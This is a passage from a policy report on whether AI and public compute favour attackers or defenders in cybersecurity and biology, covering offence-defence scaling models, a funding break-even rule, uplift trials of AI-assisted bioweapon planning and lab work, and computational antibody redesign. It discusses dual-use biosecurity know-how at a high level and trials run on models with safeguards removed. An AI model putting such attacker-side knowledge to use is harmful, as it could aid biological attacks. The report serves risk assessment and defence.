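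The case for giving defenders extra compute depends on what would happen if everyone got the tools at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that attackers of critical infrastructure would benefit more, because of "patch lag". Operators of power and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, because the systems have to run without interruption, depend on an old version of another program, or come from a developer that no longer exists. Patch lag is much less of a problem for a browser such as Chrome, which gets frequent updates. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people should share dual-use technologies freely when they favour defence, and limit them when they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe.

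Vetting may pick the wrong defenders, though. A large bank can easily prove its identity and has staff to use a new model. A small water company is likely to have older equipment, but it may have nobody to fill in the application. There is also a political objection, since differential access lets a few companies or officials decide who counts as a defender. It could become one of the plans Buterin's essay criticises for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

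Protection can spread further than access, which gives supporters a decent reply to the practical objection. If a vetted team repairs a flaw in a widely used program, every organisation that installs the update benefits, including those that would never have passed the vetting. The repair doesn't help the water company whose software no longer gets updates. The political objection is harder to answer. Published criteria, appeals and an independent body to vet applicants would help, but someone would still need the power to refuse applicants access.

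Moulange wants the same priority for biological defenders and complained in 2025 that colleagues working on pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. OpenAI's biodefence programme has since partly addressed this, but the benefit of early access depends on how well defenders use it.

### How the balance changes with scale

Governments may fail to keep attackers behind, and both sides' capabilities may then grow together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined who benefits in that case in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They argued that the offence-defence balance, the ratio of what an attacker must spend to win to what the defender spends, can change with the defender's spending. Earlier writers had usually treated this ratio as fixed, so that if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it must spend $6 million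 to beat one who spends $2 million.

For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half of a border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as good. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France had not extended them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might have done notably better.

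They then modelled the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the people responsible for the software have not. Let N be the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker finds A flaws, and the chance that the defender has missed any particular one is (N − D) ÷ N. So:

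expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker expects 9 zero-days. The number rises to 25 with 50 units each, falls back to 9 with 90, and reaches zero with 100, because the defender has then found every flaw. The attacker can use nearly everything it finds when both sides search a little, since they seldom find the same flaws. Once both search a lot, their finds mostly overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

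The formula also implies that an attacker can expect to find one zero-day with 2 units of effort against a defender who spends 50 (one twenty-fifth as much), or with 10 units against a defender who spends 90 (one ninth as much). So even when scale favours the defender, an attacker with far fewer resources can still expect to find a zero-day.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that effort pays off at a constant rate until every flaw has been found, and that nobody introduces new flaws. They found that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns and some overlap between the two sides' discoveries. More overlap favours the defender, and automated tools may well produce more of it than human experts working in their own ways. New flaws are a bigger problem, because defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they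 find flaws faster than programmers add them.

The pattern is also not universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee it:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real harm if it succeeds at even one.

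Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, two of every ten missiles get through, so an attack with a thousand missiles lands two hundred hits. When both sides spend more, the ship takes more hits, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to block every missile. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and left attackers with the advantage.

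There is a respectable argument that abundant compute could eventually make software safer than a moderate amount would. But it relies on the assumption that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it, which people who run old computer systems will find hard to accept.

### A model of finding and repairing flaws

Repair is easy to add to the model. Suppose some software has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability x. More compute raises x. Defenders repair a share p of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The attackers can use any flaw that they have found and the defenders have not repaired:

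usable flaws = 100 × x × (1 − p × x)

If p = 1, defenders repair everything they find, and the results match Garfinkel and Dafoe's. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Share of finds repaired in time | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (p = 1) | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Four-fifths (p = 0.8) | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Half (p = 0.5) | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

Repair makes very little difference when both sides find few flaws but a large difference when they find most of them. If defenders repair every flaw they find, the attackers' position starts to worsen once each side finds more than half of the flaws. In general, the turning point is x = 1/(2p), where x is the share of flaws each side finds and p is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. With p = 0.8, the turning point is 0.625. With p = 0.5, it is 1, so if defenders repair half or less of what they find, more compute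 for both sides always helps the attackers.

A subsidy for defenders is meant to increase only their compute, so the calculation is slightly different. Suppose attackers find half of 100 flaws, and public compute raises the share that defenders find from 50 to 90 percent. The number of usable flaws then falls from 25 to 5 if defenders repair every flaw they find, and from 37.5 to 27.5 if they repair half of them.

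Now suppose that the defenders' new tools leak, and attackers also find 90 percent of the flaws. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers have 9 usable flaws, down from 25 before the subsidy. If defenders repair only half, attackers have 49.5, up from 37.5. In this example, whether the public is still safer after a complete leak depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders repair.

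That comparison is unfair to the programme if attackers would get equally good tools anyway. Without the subsidy, attackers would then find 90 percent of the flaws, while defenders would find only half. If half of the flaws defenders found were repaired, attackers would have 67.5 usable flaws, compared with 49.5 under the subsidy. A critic who thinks defensive research is the main source of attackers' tools and a supporter who thinks attackers will get them regardless can therefore agree on every number in the model and still disagree about the policy.

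The model is also useful for deciding what to buy. Suppose both sides find 90 percent of the flaws and defenders repair half of those they find. If the government buys enough compute for defenders to find every flaw, the number of usable flaws falls from 49.5 to 45. If it instead pays for engineers, testing and replacement equipment that raise the repaired share to 90 percent, the number falls to 17.1. The defenders' protection depends on p, the repaired share, multiplied by their chance of finding a flaw, so more searching adds little once they find nearly everything. Compute can also raise p if AI writes and tests the repairs, but it helps less when a hospital can't switch off a machine to install them.

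The model omits some factors that favour defenders. Both sides may use similar AI models and so find similar flaws. In the extreme case where they find exactly the same flaws and defenders repair them all, attackers have none left to exploit at any level of compute. If defenders repair only half and x = 0.9, attackers still have 45, so overlap does not make up for slow repair. Defenders can also detect an intruder and limit the damage, and many flaws are too minor or too difficult to exploit.

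The model also omits factors that hurt defenders. Programmers keep adding flaws, and a published patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before everyone has installed it. Attackers can also get in by tricking staff, which doesn't require a software flaw. And as Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise, an attacker may need only one flaw. If all 100 flaws are in the control system of a single power station, reducing the usable ones from 49.5 to 9 may not protect it. If each is in a different hospital, the same reduction leaves about 40 fewer hospitals exposed. So the model suits widespread, opportunistic attacks much better than a determined attack on one important target.

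The speed at which defenders repair real software has to be measured from field records, and it probably varies a lot. A browser that updates itself may be near the top row of the table and a water system below the bottom row, so the same public compute could protect the browser but endanger the water system.

### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, and their result doesn't easily carry over to such attacks. A developer can write a software patch once and copy it to a million computers at almost no cost. Nobody can patch a pathogen that is already spreading. A vaccine instead protects the people who might catch it, and somebody has to make, transport and administer a dose for each of them.

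Moulange, drawing on a RAND paper, lists ways biology favours attackers. Pathogens copy themselves and spread while manufacturers are still making the countermeasure. A single vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of doses of vaccine. An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, or perhaps engineer a new one, and defenders have to prepare for all of them. An attacker who fails can try again, but a single failure to stop a pandemic could be a disaster. The only advantage listed for defenders, though a considerable one, is that they have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly.

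Protection also has to reach a large part of the population before it can stop an epidemic. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, about two-thirds of people must be immune before the epidemic stops growing. With a vaccine that prevents infection in 90 percent of recipients, that means vaccinating about 74 percent of people. This helps defenders somewhat, because the unvaccinated quarter also become safer.

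Compute can only speed up the steps that depend on computing, so the physical steps limit how much it can achieve. Take, as an example with hypothetical figures, a vaccine that needs 2 months to design, 6 to test and 12 to manufacture and distribute. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total falls from 20 months to 18.2, a saving of only 9 percent. AI might shorten the other stages too, for example by choosing candidates that are easier to manufacture.

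An attacker with a dangerous design also has to make it, and if laboratory skill is the main obstacle, a better model of proteins may hardly help. This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that biological risk will rise as fast as AI capability, but it is weaker if AI can also coach people through the laboratory work.

Saving time matters more at some stages of an outbreak response than at others. Infections that double every week grow from 100 to about 100 million in 20 weeks if nothing slows the spread. A vaccine that arrives after 18 months instead of 20 could save many lives in later waves but would miss the first entirely. Detecting the outbreak four weeks earlier would mean one-sixteenth as many infections when the response begins. Earlier detection therefore has the stronger theoretical case of the British AI Biosecurity Lab's two initial tasks, provided that officials act on the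 warning.

Detection also helps attackers less. Moulange contrasts protein design with microbial forensics (working out whether somebody engineered a pathogen and where it came from) and argues that forensics and similar tools give attackers no advantage. That slightly overstates the case, because anyone who can freely query a detector can learn what it misses. But a government can restrict access to a detector without making it useless, and misusing one could do much less harm than misusing a tool that designs new proteins.

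Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions, the problem in biology is mostly that defenders can't cover every point of attack. Developing separate vaccines for 1,500 pathogens is unrealistic, so measures that work against many pathogens at once are more promising. Sandberg suggests universal vaccines, which would protect against a whole class of pathogens. Buterin welcomes the growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air in *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up to the original essay. Compute could plausibly help to design a universal vaccine, but cleaner air mostly requires installing ventilation and filters. A government that took this theory seriously might therefore spend a good part of its biosecurity budget on building work.

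### A break-even rule

Even a programme that favours defenders could do more harm than good if its research leaks. One way to compare the two is to fund a programme only if

D > C + q × L × c

D is the average harm that the programme averts and nobody else would have averted, and C is the programme's cost. The chance that the programme causes a dangerous leak is q, and L is the harm that the leaked capability would cause. The share of that harm that would not have happened anyway is c, which is small if attackers were about to get the same capability from another source.

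Rearranging the rule gives the highest chance of a leak that the programme can tolerate:

maximum q = (D − C) ÷ (L × c)

Suppose D is £2 billion, C is £0.1 billion and L is £100 billion. These numbers are illustrative, although C matches the British government's contribution to the Lab. If the leak would cause all of the harm (c = 1), the programme is worth funding as long as the chance of a leak is below 1.9 percent. If nine-tenths of the harm would have happened anyway (c = 0.1), the limit is 19 percent.

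| Harm from a leak (L) | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £100bn | 1.9% | 3.8% | 19% |
| £1,000bn | 0.19% | 0.38% | 1.9% |

These limits apply to the programme's whole life, so a limit of 1.9 percent over ten years allows a chance of only about 0.19 percent a year.

If the disaster that the programme might prevent is as bad as the one it might cause, an average benefit of £2 billion could mean a 2 percentage point cut in the chance of a £100 billion disaster. With c = 1, the programme then has to reduce the chance of disaster by more than its own leaks add to it, plus a small margin to cover its cost. Doubling that cost from £100 million to £200 million would lower the limit only from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. On these numbers, the choice between those two budgets matters much less than the choice of what research the Lab should do.

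The value of c should depend on the project. It is low for research on a weakness that many people could soon find for themselves, and protection against such a weakness is urgent. Research that creates a new danger in order to study it may have a c close to 1, and may protect against a threat that would not otherwise have arisen. The rule therefore favours defence against capabilities that are already spreading.

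Officials who want to fund a project will be tempted to assume a low c and a high D, and having many funders makes this worse. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. If ten agencies independently consider a harmful project and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is 65 percent. Sandberg points out that good projects benefit for the same reason, since they need only one funder to see their value. This suggests that agencies should be free to fund safe defensive work on their own but should share their assessments before funding anything that could leak catastrophically.

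The rule also treats a 1.9 percent chance of losing £100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of £1.9 billion. Many people would want a wider margin when the loss is irreversible and consists largely of deaths. If a government counted harm from a leak at twice its estimated value, the limit would fall to 0.95 percent. A programme can satisfy the rule and still be a poor use of money, because the rule compares it only with doing nothing. Spending the £100 million on repairing old hospital software might avert more harm, and there would be much less to leak.

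## Controlled trials: does AI help people make biological weapons?

In controlled trials, recent AI models have helped people a good deal with written biology work such as planning. The one large laboratory trial showed no clear benefit for novices, but it tested models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and set both the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. If people chose their own group, the AI users might do better just because they were keener or more skilled. The control group gets the internet because a would-be attacker already has it.

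Graders should be "blinded", meaning they do not know whose work they are marking, because a grader who expects AI to help may mark its users generously. Careful researchers also register in advance what they will count as success, so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

Researchers often report the result as a ratio of the two groups' success rates. If 20 percent of the AI group and 10 percent of the control group succeed, the ratio is 2. With ten people in each group, that would mean two successes against one, which could easily be luck. Researchers therefore also report a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 8, AI may have made no difference, or it may have made people eight times as likely to succeed.

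Participants in these trials write a plan, answer questions or do laboratory work with harmless materials. Nobody makes a weapon, so the researchers have to judge how far the results apply to a real attack.

### Trials of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), one of the earliest studies, describes a RAND red-team exercise in which teams played attackers and planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating that as conclusive because of the study's limits. RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three, so one unusually good team could have shifted the average. The models also dated from 2023, and the result is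 now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic got a different result with later models. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. The trials therefore show how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards, rather than an ordinary user of the public version. The groups had 8 to 10 people each, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 in early 2024 and found only small gains that were not statistically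 significant. Most of the public evidence on planning therefore comes from one company testing its own products.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a harder trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks). Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

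| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. But even the best protocol contained two critical failures, so none of the plans would have worked. The biologists' plans were also not visibly better than what the model produced alone.

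Users of Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than users of the older Opus 4.5, but these groups were so small that the difference doesn't mean much. It might be chance, or it might be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days while the other groups had three. Anthropic also did not report whether it had assigned people to the groups at random.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested larger teams with its next model, Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced AI user, planned a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most of the work, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Self-reported uplift is weak evidence, especially when the plans would have failed.

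In one defensive exercise, six teams of one biologist and one AI specialist each designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But every team had the model, so the exercise compared generalists with specialists and did not measure uplift from AI. When Anthropic repeated it in September with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. If AI can partly replace scarce expertise, it can presumably do so for defenders as well as attackers.

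As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. The company says it is hard to be sure that the models can do this, so it would be a mistake to cite the classification as a finding.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Much of the alarm about AI and biology comes from knowledge tests, which need no human participants once experts have set a standard. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Fifty-seven virologists wrote its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong. Many of the questions include an image, and they leave out explicitly hazardous material.

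Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 percent on average. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounted that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of them. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in April 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent in September, more than two and a half times the experts' average. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that, on three of the biosecurity organisation's four knowledge tests, this OpenAI model beat every model it had previously tested.

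Scores are comparable only if developers used the same version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a set of 279 questions but gives results only for the 107 that need no image. Anthropic changed its own version during 2026, which moved some models' scores by 3 or 4 percentage points.

The Virology Capabilities Test has remained useful for longer than most. Epoch AI found that models had come close to perfect scores on most public tests of this kind, and such scores no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. But even a demanding test gives the model a well-framed question, often with the relevant evidence attached. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter, ask the question and then put the answer into practice.

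### The laboratory trial of novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of its kind to test whether novices could do all this with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using a harmless virus, participants attempted five tasks that resembled stages in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

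An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Two couriers collected and shuffled everyone's samples, so the staff who judged them did not know which group each sample came from. The participants knew whether they had AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and the charity Sentinel Bio funded the trial. Hong and colleagues consulted both funders on the design but say that neither had authority over it.

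The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The numbers are too small to prove that AI does not help novices in the laboratory, though some people have taken this result as proof. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

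The other results mostly favour AI, though modestly. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. It still provides a rough upper limit, suggesting that models of that period did not triple a novice's chances.

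The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is less decisive than it sounds, because participants had to pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so a small lead at the start can carry through to the end.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study, found that novices who used AI for biology problems on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. Because AI helps so little at the bench, some of the benefit it gives on computer-based problems seems not to carry over to laboratory work.

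The usual explanation is tacit skill, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected tacit skill to make difficult. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people, everyone also did surprisingly well on basic laboratory work, with or without AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, their own and their colleagues', and not on a trial.

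Bad advice from the models explains at least part of the gap. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for a planning step in the DNA task that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting this step right because the materials they requested included the correct ones. The notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

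If everyone who started the task had received perfect advice and then succeeded at the same rate as the people who spotted good advice, about 25 of the 60 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those people may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that better models could have raised the success rate considerably without any improvement in manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that held people back, and cope better with badly written questions. That undermines the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that a lack of hands-on skill will stop novices however good the models become.

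Novices also failed to get the best out of the models. Zhang found that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed in growing cells. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. The best agents met only about 41 percent of the graders' criteria, but tests with one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The models may need an experienced biologist to steer them, because novices usually can't supply such hints.

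This makes the choice of participants important. Anthropic's protocol trial used biologists with PhDs, who could recognise some of the model's mistakes, while Active Site deliberately recruited people who could not. A trained biologist with bad intentions would start much closer to success than a novice and might also gain more from AI in the laboratory, but none of these laboratory trials measured how much AI helps trained biologists.

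Some of the apparent disagreement between the two kinds of study about what AI does also comes from how they were scored. Graders of written plans can give a better plan more marks even if it would still fail, while Active Site's main measure counted only people who had completed every core task. By that stricter standard, the written trials look less alarming, since nobody using Mythos Preview wrote a protocol without a critical failure. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, their results looked more like those of the written trials.

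The lag between testing and publication makes these results harder to apply. Active Site's participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. The results came out in February 2026, and Anthropic released three more capable models between April and September. A government that wants current evidence has to keep repeating such trials. Computing power would be a minor part of the cost. Even the heaviest AI user in Active Site's trial used only about 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the participants together spent more than 22,000 hours in a staffed laboratory.

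### What no ethical trial can measure

Researchers cannot ask people to make a dangerous pathogen, so they can't find out whether success with a harmless virus would carry over to a dangerous one. They also cannot build what participants design on paper. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the biological designs from its trials of Mythos 5 would work. Experts can spot an obvious error in a plan, but they may approve one that would fail or reject one that would succeed.

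The trials also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and kept the tasks separate so participants did not have to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have to get equipment without arousing suspicion, and might order DNA from a company that screens orders. But an attacker could also spend years on the project, choose the easiest route and recruit help, while Active Site's novices had eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home.

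A catastrophe may need only one capable and determined person, but trials measure the effect on typical participants and can miss rare successes. Suppose AI raised the chance of success from zero to one in a thousand. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would then have a 93 percent chance of producing no successes. Yet if 100,000 people seriously tried, about 100 would succeed. A larger trial would help a little, but volunteers for paid laboratory work may have little in common with the few people who want to cause an epidemic.

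Nobody knows how many such people there are or how many the remaining obstacles would deter, so uplift doesn't translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

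## Laboratory results: what computing has done for biological defence

Researchers can test biological defences more directly than attacks, because they can make an antibody and see whether it stops a virus. These tests have shown that computing can repair antibodies that no longer work and help to design new ones. But design is now often the quickest stage of developing a countermeasure, so more compute would probably save little time once an outbreak has begun, though it could achieve more beforehand.

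### How GUIDE repaired an antibody

GUIDE (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering), a US military programme that relies on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's supercomputers, is probably the best-documented use of public compute in biodefence. It grew out of work on Evusheld, a pair of antibodies that AstraZeneca sold to protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19.

An antibody is a protein that attaches to a specific part of a virus and can neutralise it, meaning stop it from infecting cells. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, COV2-2130, one of Evusheld's two antibodies, lost so much potency that it no longer protected people. The Livermore team tried to restore its potency by changing a few of its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. By starting from an already authorised antibody, the team avoided the slow process of discovering a new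 one.

Desautels, in *Active Learning for Rapid Design of Vaccines and Antibodies*, describes software that works in a closed loop. In outline:

1. Fast programs estimate how each possible change would affect the antibody's grip on the virus.
2. A supercomputer simulates the movement of atoms for some of the changes, which takes far more compute.
3. A machine-learning algorithm uses the estimates to decide which combinations to evaluate next, and eventually picks a batch for the laboratory.
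4. Biologists make those antibodies and measure how well they work. The team can feed the results into another round.

The programs and the simulations both estimate ΔΔG, the change in binding energy caused by changing an amino acid. A negative value means a tighter grip:

change in binding strength = e^(−ΔΔG ÷ 0.6)

Here ΔΔG is in kilocalories per mole, and 0.6 is roughly the constant for room temperature. An improvement of 1.4 makes binding about ten times as strong, so small errors in ΔΔG matter. When the team later predicted the effect of one mutation in the virus, it gave uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.9 for two variants. Errors of that size would make the predicted binding strength wrong by a factor of about 2 to 4.5. The computer can therefore produce a good shortlist but can't reliably identify the best candidate on it.

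The team sent 376 of more than 10^17 (a hundred thousand trillion) possible antibodies to the laboratory, according to Medical Xpress' *Team develops computational approach to redesign antibodies for broader effectiveness*. The simulations took one million GPU-hours on Sierra, a government supercomputer. Desautels says the computational design took "a matter of weeks".

The best designs neutralised the Delta variant, the first Omicron strains and several later ones, including BA.2, BA.4 and BA.5. Washington University confirmed the top candidates' potency against real virus and in animals. The team published the study in *Nature* in 2024 as *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*.

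A million GPU-hours is a lot for a university group but not for a government. Isambard-AI could supply it in under eight days, and at the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour it would cost $2.5 million.

The study does not show how much of the success depended on the supercomputer, because nobody tested a comparable batch of antibodies chosen without it. Other groups have also repaired antibodies. *Optimizing a human monoclonal antibody for better neutralization of SARS-CoV-2* describes how researchers combined energy calculations with laboratory mutations to produce three antibodies that each neutralised all 36 variants tested.

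The virus also kept changing. By the time the *Nature* study appeared, more than two years after Omicron emerged, GUIDE's repaired antibodies were not potent against the newest strains. The computational design took weeks, so speeding it up would not have solved this problem.

### A second antibody, designed in advance

*Preemptive optimization of a clinical antibody for broad neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Zhu, Rajan et al., 2025) describes GUIDE's next project. The researchers started with AZD3152, another AstraZeneca antibody, and looked for viral mutations that could defeat it but were not yet common. They then redesigned the antibody to work against 24 existing variants and 20 that might emerge. They evaluated about 137,000 antibody sequences by computer and tested two batches in the laboratory.

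| Stage | Antibodies remaining |
| --- | --- |
| First batch made | 187 |
| Still attached to three variants | 101 |
| Blocked the virus from its human receptor | 41 |
| Improved on the original against both test mutations | 11 |
| Second batch made | 188 |
| Attached well with and without the main mutation | 20 |
| Highly potent against a variant with that mutation | 11 |
| Passed a two-week heat test | 4 |
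| Chosen as the lead | 1 |

None of the first batch of antibodies was good enough to use as a treatment, but the results helped the team to choose the second batch. Laboratory testing is therefore part of the design process as well as a final check. It is needed because even an antibody that neutralises the virus well is of little use to a manufacturer if it deteriorates badly when heated. In the heat test, seven of the 11 most potent antibodies did so, and two of them clumped together completely.

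One of the mutations the team had prepared for became common during the project. Against one variant that carried it, the original antibody needed a concentration of 977 nanograms per millilitre to reach half its full effect, and the chosen redesign needed only 11. Against another, the concentration needed fell from 1,142 to 8.5. Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as about 100-fold.

But the virus then made a much larger evolutionary jump. The redesigned antibody was practically useless against a later variant, KP.3, needing more than 7,000 nanograms per millilitre. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their approach works well against gradual evolution but less well against sudden jumps. An engineered pathogen might well resemble a jump, since its designer could make many changes at once.

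This kind of preparation is also dual-use. A drug's makers can improve it if they know which mutations defeat it, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to choose which mutations to create. The team reduced the danger by testing fragments of viral protein on yeast cells, which avoided making a resistant virus. The knowledge is still sensitive for pathogens more dangerous than this virus, which has already infected most of the world.

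### The biodefence computer and its laboratory

In August 2024 American officials opened a supercomputer for biodefence and a Rapid Response Laboratory at Livermore. LLNL's *Partnerships* (2024) reports a $20 million investment in the two. The laboratory's robots can make and test hundreds of computer-designed proteins at a time. Livermore had outsourced much of this work in its early design campaigns, so the new laboratory addressed a delay from outsourcing that more computing could not have fixed.

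The Department of Defense's *DOD Introduces New Supercomputer Focused on Biodefense Capabilities* lists disease surveillance, studying threats and developing countermeasures among the computer's purposes. The department intended to let other agencies, allies, universities and companies use it. Data Center Dynamics' *DoD launches new biological defense supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore lab* notes that officials did not release its specifications, so it is hard to judge whether it was good value.

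There is little public evidence of results since then. LabKey (2026), which supplies software to the laboratory, announced in June 2026 that the laboratory was operating and testing AI-designed antibodies. The announcement shows that the laboratory is in use but gives little evidence of what it has achieved. The new computer probably contributed little to the second GUIDE antibody, because the variants that antibody targeted emerged in 2023. Biodefence programmes may keep some results secret, but for now the public case for the $20 million depends largely on work done with older machines.

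GUIDE's managers also put less emphasis on computing than one might expect. In *GUIDE Program Prepares DOD to Defend Against the Unknown*, an article for the US Army, Burkhalter (2024) writes that the programme's real power is the "tight integration with experimental design and validation". She says developing a drug usually takes ten years and costs $1.5 billion. The million GPU-hours for the first antibody would cost about one six-hundredth of that. The comparison slightly understates the computing a new drug would need, because the team was repairing an existing one, but even ten times as much would be a small part of the total cost.

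### How far protein design has advanced

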